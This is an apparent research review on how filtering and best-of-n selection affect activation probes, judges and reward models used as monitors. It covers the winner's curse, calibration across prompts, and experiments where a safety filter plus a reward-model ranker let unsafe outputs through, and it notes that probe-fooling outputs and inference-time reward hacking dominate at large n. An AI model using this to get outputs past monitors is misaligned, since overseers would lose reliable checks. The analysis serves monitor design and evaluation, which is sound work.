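Filtering and best-of-n don't change the model or the probe, so they can affect the probe's value as a monitor only by changing which outputs it scores. In simple cases, probability theory is enough to work out the effect. For a single prompt, the score largely keeps its meaning. Its meaning changes more when prompts differ in difficulty, or when n is so large that the result depends on a few extreme scores.

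### Filtering

Suppose a model writes 1,000 outputs, of which 200 are wrong. A probe flags 160 of the wrong outputs and 80 of the 800 right ones, and the developer discards everything it flags. That leaves 760 outputs, 40 of them wrong, so the error rate has fallen from 20% to 5.3%. In general, with π, R and F again standing for the share of wrong outputs, recall and the false-positive rate,

error rate after filtering = π(1 − R) / (π(1 − R) + (1 − π)(1 − F))

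If the developer runs the same probe over the 760 remaining outputs with the same threshold, it flags none of them, because the filter has already removed every output it would flag. Its recall on the remaining errors is zero, so the lack of a flag doesn't help the developer tell which outputs are right. The probe still works as well as before on new outputs from the same model. In 1,000 of them, it would again flag about 240, and about 160 of those outputs would be wrong.

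The score is still somewhat informative, because the 760 outputs differ in how close they came to the threshold. How informative it is depends on how the scores are distributed. Suppose the scores of right and wrong outputs follow two normal curves of equal width. The rates above then put the centres of the curves 2.12 standard deviations apart, which gives an AUROC of 0.93 before filtering and 0.83 among the 760 outputs. If the developer lowers the threshold until the probe flags another 80 right outputs, it will also flag 20 of the 40 remaining errors. Someone who checks those 100 outputs will therefore catch half the remaining errors, although only 20% of the new alarms are true, compared with 67% of the original ones.

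Filtering doesn't affect calibration either. It keeps or discards each output based only on its score, so it keeps either all of the outputs with an estimated error probability of 0.1 or none of them. If it keeps them, they are wrong as often as before. This is true for any mixture of prompts, provided that the developer doesn't generate replacements for the discarded outputs.

### The winner's curse

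Best-of-n compares outputs with each other instead of with a threshold. From here on, a higher score means a better output. For example, the score could be 1 minus the probe's estimated chance of error.

In the simplest model, the score is the output's true quality plus noise, where noise is whatever makes the score differ from the quality. Let quality and noise be independent normal variables, each with mean 0 and variance 1. A probe gives the same text the same score every time, so running it again and averaging the scores doesn't reduce the noise.

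The scores have a variance of 2 and therefore a standard deviation of 1.41. The largest of 16 independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.77, so the best of 16 scores averages 1.41 × 1.77 = 2.50. Quality and noise vary equally, so on average they contribute equally to a high score. The winner therefore averages 1.25 in quality and 1.25 in noise.

| Outputs drawn | Winner's average score | Winner's average quality |
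|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 |

In this model, the winner gets better as n grows, but its score rises twice as much as its quality. The gap between the two therefore widens with every increase in n.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analysed the same effect in business decisions. It showed that if a manager picks the option with the highest estimated value, the actual value will on average be lower than the estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. In the paper's simplest example, quoted in the forum entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a standard error of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. Real differences between the options reduce the problem, and a 2007 correction to the paper's simulated figures did not change that conclusion.

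The winner's curse doesn't require many candidates. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studies AI systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it does better on a small test. If a rewrite is actually worse than the current version by one standard error of the test, it will still sometimes score higher by luck. When it does, the test overstates its value by an average of 1.53 standard errors.

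### Shrinking the score

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to replace each estimate with its posterior mean, which is the average true value of everything that would receive that estimate. In the normal model, with average quality μ and score S, the posterior mean is

E[quality | S] = μ + r(S − μ), where r = variance of quality / variance of score

Here μ is 0 and r is 1/2, so a score of 2.50 shrinks to 1.25, which is the winner's expected quality. If the noise had a variance of 4 instead of 1, r would be 1/5, and the best of 16 would score 3.95 on average but have an expected quality of only 0.79.

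This estimate, the posterior mean, stays unbiased after selection and the raw score does not, because they are unbiased in different senses. The raw score is right on average among outputs of a given quality, which the developer doesn't know, whereas the posterior mean is right on average among outputs with a given score. Selection uses only the scores, so once an output's score is known, learning that it was selected gives no further information about its quality. Smith and Winkler call this "proper conditioning", in a passage that a reader quotes under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a blog post about their paper.

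Hu and Tang give the general size of the bias. If σ is the standard deviation of the scores and κ the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, the winner's score overstates its quality by

(1 − r) σ κ

on average. Their model also allows for an error that all the candidates share. A shared error raises or lowers every score equally, so it has no effect on which candidate wins and doesn't add to the curse. A probe may well make errors of this kind, for instance by scoring every answer about an unfamiliar subject too low. They do no harm when the developer chooses between answers to one prompt, but they matter when someone compares the scores of answers to different prompts.

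Several readers of the blog post object that shrinkage needs a prior, an idea of how quality varies before anyone sees the scores, and that a bad prior would replace one error with another. Statisticians often estimate the prior from the data. Hu and Tang took the spread of the measured gains, subtracted the part that chance would produce in a small test, and treated the rest as real variation. With tests of 16 questions, the winners' measured advantage over the other candidates was 5.0 percentage points too high on average. Shrinkage brought the average to within 0.6 points of the true figure, though an estimate from a single run was imprecise. Mudd and colleagues (2025) developed a version for online experiments that adjusts the shrinkage separately for each experiment, which makes the result less sensitive to the choice of prior. The idea has more than one origin. *The optimizer's curse*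 (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, describes a paper by the post's author that overlaps with Smith and Winkler's, appeared a year later, and also used hierarchical Bayesian analysis.

To estimate r for a probe, a developer has to label some outputs and see how quality varies with the score. The developer can't copy Hu and Tang's method directly, because a probe's noise doesn't come from a small test whose sampling error is known.

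If every score is equally noisy, shrinkage corrects the estimates but leaves the ranking unchanged. If some scores are noisier than others, it can also change which option is chosen. A commenter on the blog post imagines ten boxes of coins. One is labeled 50, and that label is exact. The labels on the other nine are off by up to 19 in either direction, and the highest of them is 60. Those nine boxes each contain 45 coins, so anyone who picks the box with the highest label gets five fewer coins than the exactly labeled box holds. A probe's scores could also differ in how noisy they are, for example if the probe were less reliable on long answers than on short ones.

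A perfectly calibrated probability needs no shrinkage, because it is already a posterior mean. If quality is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, answers that score 0.9 have an average quality of 0.9. The winner's curse therefore comes partly from treating a raw score as if it were calibrated. Whether a calibrated score stays calibrated after selection is still an open question.

### Calibration for a single prompt

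It does for one prompt and independent draws. Let the n outputs have scores S₁, …, Sₙ, and let g(s) be the probability that a single output with score s is correct. The developer selects an output by any rule that uses only the scores, and I is the index of that output.

1. The outputs are independent, so the other scores carry no information about output i. Given all n scores, it is correct with probability g(Sᵢ).
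2. The scores determine I, apart from any random tie-breaking. Given all n scores, the selected output is therefore correct with probability g(S_I).
3. Among all the cases in which the selected output has score s, this probability is always g(s), so the average is g(s) as well.

Hence P(correct | score s, selected) = P(correct | score s). Suppose that 10% of the answers to this prompt with an estimated error probability of 0.1 are wrong. Then an answer with that score that was selected as the best of 32 also has a 10% chance of being wrong. The proof covers best-of-n, filtering, and picking at random among the answers that pass a threshold.

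Selection makes the score less useful for telling good winners from bad ones. In the normal model, the correlation between score and quality is 0.71 for single outputs. If a developer repeatedly draws 16 outputs for the prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one, the correlation among the winners is about 0.48. A given difference in score still predicts the same difference in quality, but the winners' scores lie in a narrow range near the top, so they explain less of the variation in quality. A monitor can therefore stay perfectly calibrated while its AUROC falls.

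### Calibration across prompts

The proof fails when a developer pools prompts of different difficulty. Suppose half the prompts are easy and half are hard, and the model answers correctly 90% of the time on easy prompts and 10% of the time on hard ones. A probe passes 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, regardless of the prompt.

On an easy prompt, the probability that an answer is right and passes is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the probability that it is wrong and passes is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. So 0.81/0.83 = 98% of passing answers are correct. On a hard prompt, the two probabilities are 0.09 and 0.18, so only a third of passing answers are correct. For single draws over the whole mixture, (0.81 + 0.09)/(0.83 + 0.27) = 82% of passing answers are correct.

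Now let the system draw eight answers to each prompt and return any one that passes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derived an exact formula for this procedure. If a is the probability that a draw is right and passes, and b the probability that it passes at all, then

P(the system returns a correct answer) = (a/b)(1 − (1 − b)ⁿ)

The right-hand factor is the chance that at least one of the n answers passes, and a/b is the share of passing answers that are correct. On easy prompts, b is 0.83, so at least one answer nearly always passes, even with few draws. On hard prompts, a single answer passes only 27% of the time (b = 0.27), but at least one of eight passes 92% of the time. The table gives the results for 100 prompts.

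| | One draw | Eight draws |
|---|---|---|
| Answers returned on easy prompts | 41.5 | 50.0 |
| Answers returned on hard prompts | 13.5 | 46.0 |
| Correct answers returned | 45.0 | 64.1 |
| Wrong answers returned | 10.0 | 31.9 |
| Share of returned answers that are correct | 82% | 67% |

The probe is as accurate as before on each kind of prompt, but the mix of easy and hard prompts among the answers it passes has changed. With one draw, the probe rejects most answers to hard prompts, so three-quarters of the answers it passes come from easy prompts. With eight draws, nearly every hard prompt produces an answer that passes, and two-thirds of those answers are wrong. A developer who had measured the 82% on single draws would overestimate the reliability of the returned answers by 15 percentage points.

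More draws can't solve this. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, point out that resampling doesn't make a wrong answer less likely to pass, so accuracy has a ceiling however much computation the developer uses. In the example, the share of returned answers that are correct approaches 65%. Whether eight draws are better than one depends on how much harm a mistake does. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, the net gain per 100 prompts is 35.0 with one draw, 38.4 with two, 37.2 with three and 32.3 with eight, so two draws are best. Stroebl and colleagues likewise found that the best number of attempts was often below ten once they counted the harm from wrong answers that pass.

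The system could record how many answers failed before one passed, which a monitor that reports only "passed" leaves out. If the system draws answers one at a time and returns the first to pass, the returned answer in this example is correct 82% of the time when it passes on the first attempt, 60% on the second, 43% on the third and 36% on the fourth, because repeated failures are evidence that the prompt is hard.

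Best-of-n has the same problem with continuous scores. Let w_x be the share of prompts that are of type x. For that type, let f_x(s) be the density of outputs at score s, F_x(s) the share of outputs that score below s, and g_x(s) the probability that an output with score s is correct. Then

P(correct | winner scored s) = Σ w_x f_x(s) F_x(s)ⁿ⁻¹ g_x(s) / Σ w_x f_x(s) F_x(s)ⁿ⁻¹

The factor F_x(s)ⁿ⁻¹ is the probability that the other n − 1 outputs all score below s, and it equals 1 when n is 1. For a moderately good score, the factor is small on easy prompts, where another output often scores higher, and larger on hard prompts, where few outputs score that well. At any given score, selected outputs therefore come from hard prompts more often than single outputs do. If answers with that score are less reliable on hard prompts, the selected outputs will be wrong more often than the original calibration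 implies.

A probe stays calibrated if g_x(s) is the same for every type of prompt, because changing the mixture of prompts then makes no difference. The developer therefore needs a probe whose scores are accurate within each type of prompt, which calibration on a pooled test set can't show. Probes may have some advantage here, because activations can carry information about how hard a question is as well as about a particular answer. The other sampled answers can also indicate how hard the question is. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, trained a scorer that reads the activations of all the candidate answers together, and found it better calibrated on the answers it chose than a probe that scores each answer alone.

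Pooling answers across prompts can also inflate a probe's AUROC, because part of the score may come from separating easy prompts from hard ones. That doesn't help in choosing between two answers to the same prompt. Iyengar found that one language model that scored software patches had an AUROC of 0.79 over all tasks but 0.75 within a task.

### A limit on rare failures

Best-of-n can't make a rare kind of output common unless n is large. The selected output can have a property only if at least one of the n outputs has it. If each output has the property with probability p, the chance of that is at most np. For example, if one output in 10,000 contains an invented citation that the probe scores as safe, then at most 0.16% of selected outputs will contain one when n is 16.

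This bound holds even if the probe always scores invented citations highest, because selection can only pick from what the model has written. If a developer labels 3,000 outputs from the base distribution and finds no instance of a failure, p is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence, so the failure will affect fewer than about 1.6% of winners at n = 16. This estimate requires the 3,000 outputs to come from the same mixture of prompts that the system will face.

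The bound is of little use for common errors because np can exceed 1, as it does when p = 5% and n = 32. It also weakens quickly if the system selects repeatedly within one output. Choosing the best of four continuations after each of ten paragraphs can multiply the probability of a particular text by up to 4¹⁰, or about a million. Training has no comparable limit, since changing the weights can turn a rare output into the usual one.

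### The top of the ranking

The quality of the winner depends on how good the highest-scoring outputs are, and a simple identity makes this exact. For one prompt, give each output a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of outputs that score lower. Let Q(u) be the average quality of outputs at rank u. All n outputs rank below u with probability uⁿ, so the rank of the best has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. With N for the number of draws, the expected quality of the winner is

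V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N · u^(N−1) du

Averaging Q over many prompts gives the average V, as long as each output is ranked only against answers to the same prompt. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, use this identity to work out when best-of-n stops helping. The formula uses only ranks, so rescaling the score with any increasing function, including the sigmoid in a probe, leaves V unchanged. Recalibrating a probe in this way can make its scores more accurate as probabilities, but it can't improve the choice among answers to one prompt.

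As N grows, nearly all the weight moves to the top ranks. At N = 64, the winner comes from the top 1% of outputs 47% of the time. To see why this matters, suppose that an output at rank u is correct with probability u, so that half of all outputs are correct. The AUROC is then 0.83, and V(N) = N/(N + 1). Now suppose that the top 1% of outputs are all wrong, perhaps because some phrase fools the probe, and the rest are unchanged. The AUROC falls only to 0.81, but V(N) becomes N/(N + 1) × 0.99^(N+1).

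| Outputs drawn | Winner correct, no defect | Winner correct, top 1% all wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 49% |
| 4 | 80% | 76% |
| 10 | 91% | 81% |
| 64 | 98% | 51% |
| 256 | 99.6% | 8% |

With the defect, accuracy peaks at around ten draws and then falls sharply. The np bound applies here too, with p equal to 1%. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that if two probes differ only in the quality of the top fraction δ of outputs, their values of V(N) differ by at most Nδ times the range of possible quality. A defect in the top 1% therefore makes little difference with a few draws, but it dominates with several hundred.

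*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four ways true quality can change as N grows: it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The paper presents this list as complete, but the identity allows more complicated patterns if Q changes direction more than once. Suppose outputs are correct only if they rank between 0.5 and 0.9 or above 0.999. Accuracy then rises to 61% at three draws, drops to about 5% at 45 and rises again to 63% at 1,000. Gui and colleagues prove that V can never change direction more times than Q does, so if Q rises throughout, more draws never lower true quality.

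### Three kinds of error

As with Goodhart's law in general, what happens at very large N depends on how often the probe makes huge errors. For answers that are either right or wrong, Bayes' rule gives the odds that an answer with score s is right:

odds(right | s) = odds(right) × f_right(s) / f_wrong(s)

where f_right and f_wrong are the densities of the scores of right and wrong answers. Suppose that a right answer has quality 1 and a wrong one quality 0, and that the score is the quality plus an independent error. A wrong answer needs an error of s to reach score s, while a right answer needs an error of only s − 1. The question is how much less likely the larger error is.

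With Gaussian errors, an error of s becomes ever rarer relative to an error of s − 1 as s grows, so an extreme score is nearly conclusive evidence that the answer is right. With Laplace errors, whose density falls by the same factor for every unit of distance, the ratio stays constant. With heavy-tailed errors, such as those that follow Student's t distribution, huge errors are much more common, and at an extreme score errors of s and s − 1 are almost equally likely. The score then no longer helps to tell right answers from wrong ones. The table gives the probability that an answer is right at three scores, assuming that half of all answers are right, each kind of error has a scale of 1, and the t distribution has three degrees of freedom.

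| Score | Gaussian | Laplace | Student's t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 6 | 99.6% | 73% | 66% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 73% | 55% |

Gui and colleagues prove the corresponding results for best-of-n, for any bounded measure of quality. With Gaussian errors, V(N) keeps rising towards the best possible quality, but very slowly, because the winning score grows only with the square root of the logarithm of N. With Laplace errors, V(N) levels off. With heavy-tailed errors, it eventually falls back to the average quality of a single random output. In the table's t-distributed case, the best choice is 11 draws.

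These results assume that the errors have the same distribution for good and bad outputs, which may not be true of a real probe. If scores vary more among wrong answers than among right ones, best-of-n can do worse than picking at random, even with Gaussian errors. For example, if right answers' scores have mean 2 and standard deviation 1, wrong answers' scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and the two kinds of answer are equally common, the AUROC is a respectable 0.81. An answer that scores 3 is then right 79% of the time, but one that scores 5 is right 34% of the time and one that scores 7 less than 1% of the time, because hardly any right answers score that high.

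A developer can check for heavy-tailed errors by plotting the logarithm of the share of wrong answers that score above s. As s increases, the curve steepens if the errors are roughly Gaussian, is straight if they are roughly Laplace, and flattens if they are heavy-tailed. To detect unequal spread, the developer also needs to compare right and wrong answers at the top of the ranking. On real sets of answers scored by reward models, Gui and colleagues found that failures at the top were rare and all in code generation.

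Testing up to any finite N cannot rule out a decline at larger N. If even a very small proportion of the errors are heavy-tailed and the rest are Gaussian, V(N) eventually falls back to the average, and the smaller that proportion, the larger N must be before the decline is noticeable. If a developer has labelled 64 answers to each prompt and found that accuracy rises up to N = 64, that is good evidence for using best-of-64 on similar prompts, but not for using best-of-1,000.

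## What experiments on reranking and filtering found

In published experiments with up to a few hundred candidates, returning the output that a probe scores highest has mostly improved the result, though by widely varying amounts. Many probes are better at predicting which questions a model can answer than at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones, and only the second ability helps in choosing between answers to the same question.

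### Choosing among corrections of false claims

Prasad and colleagues tested best-of-n with up to 256 candidates. In their system, a probe flags probably false claims in long answers from Google's Gemma 3. The model then reconsiders each flagged claim in a separate context, where it can keep, retract or correct the claim. The researchers drew 256 of these responses per flagged claim, all from the model before any training on probe scores. For each n, a majority vote among the responses decided whether to keep, retract or correct the claim, and a probe then picked the best response that took that action. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, judged whether the chosen response had dealt with the false claim properly. For comparison, the researchers also had Gemma grade its own responses from 1 to 10 in writing, and used those grades instead of the probe's scores to select a response.

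The table averages the paper's results over three random seeds.

| Responses drawn | False claims fixed or retracted, probe | False claims fixed or retracted, written grades | True claims left alone after a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.1% | 17.1% | 37.1% |
| 4 | 23.6% | 20.3% | 14.9% |
| 16 | 28.8% | 21.2% | 4.8% |
| 64 | 32.3% | 21.9% | 1.4% |
| 256 | 34.5% | 21.8% | 0.5% |

The paper reports that the probe led by nearly 15 percentage points, although these averages give a lead of 12.6. Selection on written grades stopped helping after about 16 responses, while selection on probe scores was still helping at 256. This fits Prasad and colleagues' argument that activations can hold information a model can't report accurately. Part of the gap may come from ties, since a ten-point scale must give many of 256 responses the same grade. The gains from the probe also shrank, from 6.5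 points for the first fourfold increase in n to 2.2 for the last, so the curve may be close to levelling off.

Voting makes the model more likely to alter true claims that the monitor flags by mistake, as the right-hand column shows. A single response left such claims alone 37% of the time, but the majority of 256 responses almost never did. The figures are the same for both methods because the vote causes this, not the probe. If most responses alter a flagged claim, voting over more of them makes an alteration nearly certain. Mistaken flags were much rarer than correct ones, at about 1.2 per answer compared with 10.9. The net gain, counted as false claims dealt with minus true claims spoiled, was 1.1 claims per answer at n = 1 and 2.6 at n = 256.

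Gemini also supplied the labels that trained the probes. If Gemini tends to accept a certain kind of bad correction, the probes may have learned to score that kind highly, and Gemini's grading would not reveal the error. Picking the best of 256 would make such corrections more common. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 labels and grades by hand during the project. A large shared error is therefore unlikely, but the checks could easily have missed a rare one.

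### Probes and surface features

A probe can pick correct answers without detecting whether the reasoning is sound. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) studied a small model that runs the same layers four times for each token. The model wrote four answers to each logic puzzle, and a linear probe on its activations picked one. On the 39 test puzzles with both right and wrong answers, the probe picked a right answer 34 times, where random choice would average 23. But a selector that used only surface features, such as the answer's length and whether it contained a final-answer line, picked a right answer 35 times.

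Most of the wrong answers were easy to spot. In 34 of the 39 groups, at least one answer never reached a conclusion that a program could read, usually because the model had run out of tokens. In 26 groups, every answer that did reach one was correct. The probe's 34 successes are weak evidence that it detects correctness, because a probe that detected only whether an answer was complete would have done about as well.

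Kirin then resampled until every question had four complete answers. Of the 32 groups with both right and wrong answers, the probe picked a right answer in 27, surface features in 24, and random choice in 20.7 on average. The probe clearly beat chance, so it probably detects something beyond completeness. But 32 groups are too few to establish that it beats surface features, since the 95% interval for its advantage over them runs from −6 to +25 percentage points.

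Filtering gave a clearer result. When the system kept the highest-scoring 70% of answers, 92.6% of them were right if the score combined hidden states with surface features, compared with 88.4% if it used surface features alone. These probes used the reasoning up to the final-answer line, and the model had often stated its conclusion by then. That would weaken a claim about predicting errors in advance, but it isn't a problem for filtering finished answers, because the filter can use anything in the text.

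A probe's training data also affect which answers it can tell apart. Kirin trained other probes to rank answers from public datasets, where many of the wrong answers to maths and coding problems were made by deliberately corrupting right ones. In a small test on 16 questions, those probes did no better than chance at separating the model's own right and wrong answers.

### Known questions and right answers

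Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, give the clearest case of a probe that works well as a monitor but poorly for choosing among answers. They trained a linear probe on trivia questions to predict whether the answer a model was about to give would be right. On new trivia questions, the probe for Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, had an AUROC of 0.95 and an average calibration gap of only 0.015. The researchers then drew 32 answers to each question and used the probe to choose among them.

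| Question set | Single answer correct | Probe's choice correct | Majority answer correct | At least one of 32 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 77.8% | 77.1% | 87.9% |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 31.5% | 30.6% | 44.7% |
| NQ-open | 44.0% | 45.8% | 49.2% | 69.5% |
| SimpleQA | 6.6% | 7.4% | 7.7% | 24.6% |

The single-answer figures come from a separate sample of ten answers per question. The probe did about as well as taking the most common answer, which needs no probe. It captured about a third of the possible improvement on TriviaQA, but it captured hardly any on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions.

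The AUROC of 0.95 mostly reflects the probe's ability to distinguish questions the model can answer from questions it can't. When Xi and colleagues compared only right and wrong answers to the same question, the AUROC was 0.650 for Qwen and 0.637 for a second model. The training data may partly explain these lower AUROCs. It consisted of about 10,000 answers to 10,000 questions, so it hardly ever included both a right and a wrong answer to the same question.

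Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, trained a scorer on eight solutions to each of 6,000 problems and got much larger gains. The scorer is linear but reads every layer. It gives each token a score and a weight, and rates the solution by the weighted average. On competition maths problems, it raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 47.2% for a single solution to 55.4% with four, 59.4% with 16 and 62.6% with 64. A few of the other curves dipped by about a point, but with 500 test problems a difference that small is well within chance. Both the task and the training data differ from Xi and colleagues'. A worked solution can go wrong at a visible step, whereas a model that doesn't know a date has little basis for choosing between two guesses. The paper mainly compares the scorer with reward models that read the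 text, which may be easier to beat than a majority vote.

Other systems use hidden-state scores more cautiously than by picking the single highest-scoring output. *ThoughtProbe* (2025) describes using a classifier on hidden states to guide a search through many branches of reasoning. A majority vote chose better final answers than the highest-scoring branch, but combining the scores from many branches beat both. *Getting the Parameters Right* (2026) describes a method for choosing among candidate tool calls. Some versions keep the model's default call unless the probe's scores clearly favour another. The same probe also guides the model's training, so it reranks outputs that it has already helped to shape. *TrajSelector* (2025) describes a small scorer that rates each step of a solution from hidden states and returns the solution with the best combined rating. The model that writes the solutions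 stays frozen.

### Judges and reward models

The remaining experiments use learned scorers, usually language models, instead of probes. These scorers take text as input rather than another model's activations. The mathematics of selection is the same, but their errors may differ from a probe's.

A judge's scores can also agree well with reference scores overall but be poor for choosing among responses to the same prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 graded four responses to each of 5,000 user prompts from 0 to 100. The grades had a correlation of 0.47 with reference scores overall, but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Choosing the highest-graded response achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choice would have achieved. It found the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with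 25% for random choice.

Differences between prompts accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in GPT-5's grades. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different grades, and it graded 67% of pairs of responses to the same prompt equally. When Landesberg asked it to compare two responses directly, ties fell from 60% to 4% and the share of the possible improvement it achieved rose from 21% to 61%. That test had only two candidates per choice and included some very easy pairs. The gains were less consistent in stricter tests with four candidates. A linear probe rarely produces ties because its scores are continuous, but Xi and colleagues' results show that it can still be poor at distinguishing between answers to the same question.

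Gui and colleagues' integral formula shows how the winner's quality depends on the top of the ranking. They also tested whether selection eventually makes the output worse, using 13 reward models on five tasks with 32 public answers per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, the top-scoring eighth of answers was at least as accurate as the average answer, and the six exceptions were all in code generation. Only one combination met the paper's strict test for a downturn, in which accuracy first rises and then clearly falls. Its accuracy peaked at two draws and had fallen 5.9 percentage points by 32. In three others, selection reduced accuracy from the start, eventually by between 7.6 and 17.1 points.

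Gui and colleagues also drew 256 answers to each problem in two sets of maths problems and scored them with four reward models. Accuracy did not clearly decline with more draws for any reward model that was given both the question and the answer. When one reward model was given only the answer, accuracy peaked at four draws and fell by 6.0 points by 256 draws. But this decline was no longer statistically clear when the researchers kept the usual chat format and masked only the question, so the change in format may have caused it.

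In some of Guo and colleagues' comparisons, reward models also fail on maths in the ordinary format. The table compares two of these failures with the results of the group's linear scorer.

| Model and problems | Scorer | 1 draw | 4 draws | 16 draws | 64 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B, competition maths | Linear, on hidden states | 51.0% | 57.8% | 61.6% | 62.8% |
| Ministral-8B, competition maths | Starling-7B, on text | 51.0% | 53.8% | 50.2% | 47.0% |
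| Llama-3.2-3B, school maths | Linear, on hidden states | 53.0% | 80.0% | 86.4% | 87.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, school maths | Math-Shepherd-7B, on text | 53.0% | 54.8% | 49.8% | 43.4% |

Math-Shepherd raised Ministral's accuracy on the same school problems from 79.6% to 86.8%, so the failure depended on the pairing of scorer and model, not on the scorer alone. Gui and colleagues also found that the risk depended on the pairing. The linear scorer had an advantage because it was trained on the same models and datasets it was tested on, so its better results don't prove that hidden states are a safer basis for selection than text.

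Ordinary ranking accuracy was a good predictor of where a limit on n would help. Gui and colleagues made the predictions on half of each dataset and checked them on the other half. Ranking accuracy over all the answers had an AUROC of 0.972, and the accuracy of the top-scoring answers had an AUROC of 0.983, a difference that could be due to chance. In the six bad combinations, limiting n in this way gained an average of 9.2 percentage points over always drawing 32 answers.

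### Filtering with one model and ranking with another

Many systems discard outputs that a safety filter rejects, then return the remaining output that a different model ranks highest. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studied how the errors of the two models combine. The filter sometimes accepts an unsafe output, and the ranking model may then score it highly.

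For any score t, let A be the probability that a single output is safe, passes the filter and gets more than t from the ranker. Let B be the same probability for an unsafe output. Then

P(the system returns an unsafe output) ≥ (1 − A)ᴺ − (1 − A − B)ᴺ

The right-hand side is the probability that at least one of the N outputs is unsafe, passes the filter and scores above t, while no safe output both passes and scores above t. The system must then return an unsafe output. Suppose 1% of outputs are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe output. If t is the highest safe score, A is 0 and B is 0.01, so the system returns an unsafe output at least 63% of the time with 100 draws and at least 99% of the time with 500.

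Wachi and colleagues prove that if unsafe outputs become common enough relative to safe ones at the highest ranker scores, the probability of choosing an unsafe output approaches 1 as the number of draws, N, grows. This can happen even if the filter almost never errs and both the filter and the ranker are accurate on average. In a simulation, 39% of outputs were safe and accepted, 1% were unsafe and accepted, and the other 60% were unsafe and rejected. The ranker's errors were five times as large on the accepted unsafe outputs as on the safe ones. The share of unsafe choices rose from 2.3% with one draw to 99.96% with 8,192.

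The researchers then drew 256 responses to each of 714 harmful requests from Qwen2.5-7B. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, filtered the responses, and a separate classifier judged which accepted responses were unsafe. When a reward model called Beaver did the ranking, the share of unsafe choices rose from 9.1% with one draw to 13.4% with 256. When another reward model, Skywork, did the ranking, the share fell to 6.8%. The responses and the filter's decisions were identical in both cases.

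The ranker selects an unsafe response if the filter accepts only unsafe responses, or if it accepts both kinds and an unsafe one scores highest.

| Share of choices | 1 draw | 256 draws, Beaver | 256 draws, Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, no safe response accepted | 9.1% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Unsafe, outscored the safe responses | 0% | 11.7% | 5.3% |
| All unsafe choices | 9.1% | 13.4% | 6.8% |

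The percentages exclude cases in which the filter rejected every response, and the parts may not add up exactly because of rounding. With one draw, there is nothing to rank, so every unsafe choice is the filter's error. With more draws, at least one safe response nearly always passes the filter, and the outcome then depends on the ranking. The two reward models rank the same accepted responses, so the difference between 13.4% and 6.8% comes entirely from their rankings. A different filter, ShieldGemma, showed the same pattern with a smaller overall rise.

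A developer who uses a probe as the filter therefore can't use the probe's accuracy alone to predict how many errors will get through. The ranker chooses among the outputs that pass the filter, including the errors the probe missed, and this may make those errors more or less common in what users see.

Wachi and colleagues also tried a selection rule that limits how far the system can depart from choosing at random among the accepted responses. With Beaver as the ranker, this rule kept the rate of unsafe responses closer to the starting rate than ordinary best-of-n did. With Skywork, it returned unsafe responses 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for best-of-n, because it made less use of a ranker that favored safe responses. The rule therefore limits the harm from a bad ranker but also the benefit from a good one. All of these percentages depend on the classifier used as ground truth,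 which makes mistakes.

### Errors among the chosen outputs

Nearly all of these experiments measure the quality of the chosen outputs, but most don't test whether the score used to choose them can still find the errors among them. Checking this would often require no new data. For instance, Gui and colleagues' public answers already include correctness labels and reward-model scores.

In Wachi and colleagues' system, as with any filter, running Llama Guard again at the same threshold would catch none of the unsafe choices.

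Kirin reports a figure that comes closer to the missing measurement. Of 1,855 logic answers that agreed with all the other readable answers to the same question, only 36 were wrong. A probe that used only the first 48 tokens of reasoning still separated these from the right answers with an AUROC of 0.69. If the probe's scores for right and wrong answers followed normal distributions of equal width, a threshold that flagged 10% of the right answers would catch 28% of the wrong ones, and about one in 19 flagged answers would be wrong. But these answers were selected by agreement, and selecting them by the probe's own score would be a harder test for the probe.

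Xi and colleagues' results suggest that a probe that is poor at choosing between answers to the same question could remain a fairly good monitor. Their probe's score mostly reflects whether the model knows the subject, and choosing between answers to one question can't remove the differences between questions. The selected answers to unfamiliar questions should therefore still tend to score lower than those to familiar ones. A probe that is better at choosing within a question may lose more of its value as a monitor, because the wrong answers it selects are the ones it mistakenly scored highly. The first prediction could be tested directly with Xi and colleagues' data, which include 32 scored and graded answers to every question.

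## Whether this is the same problem as reusing a holdout set

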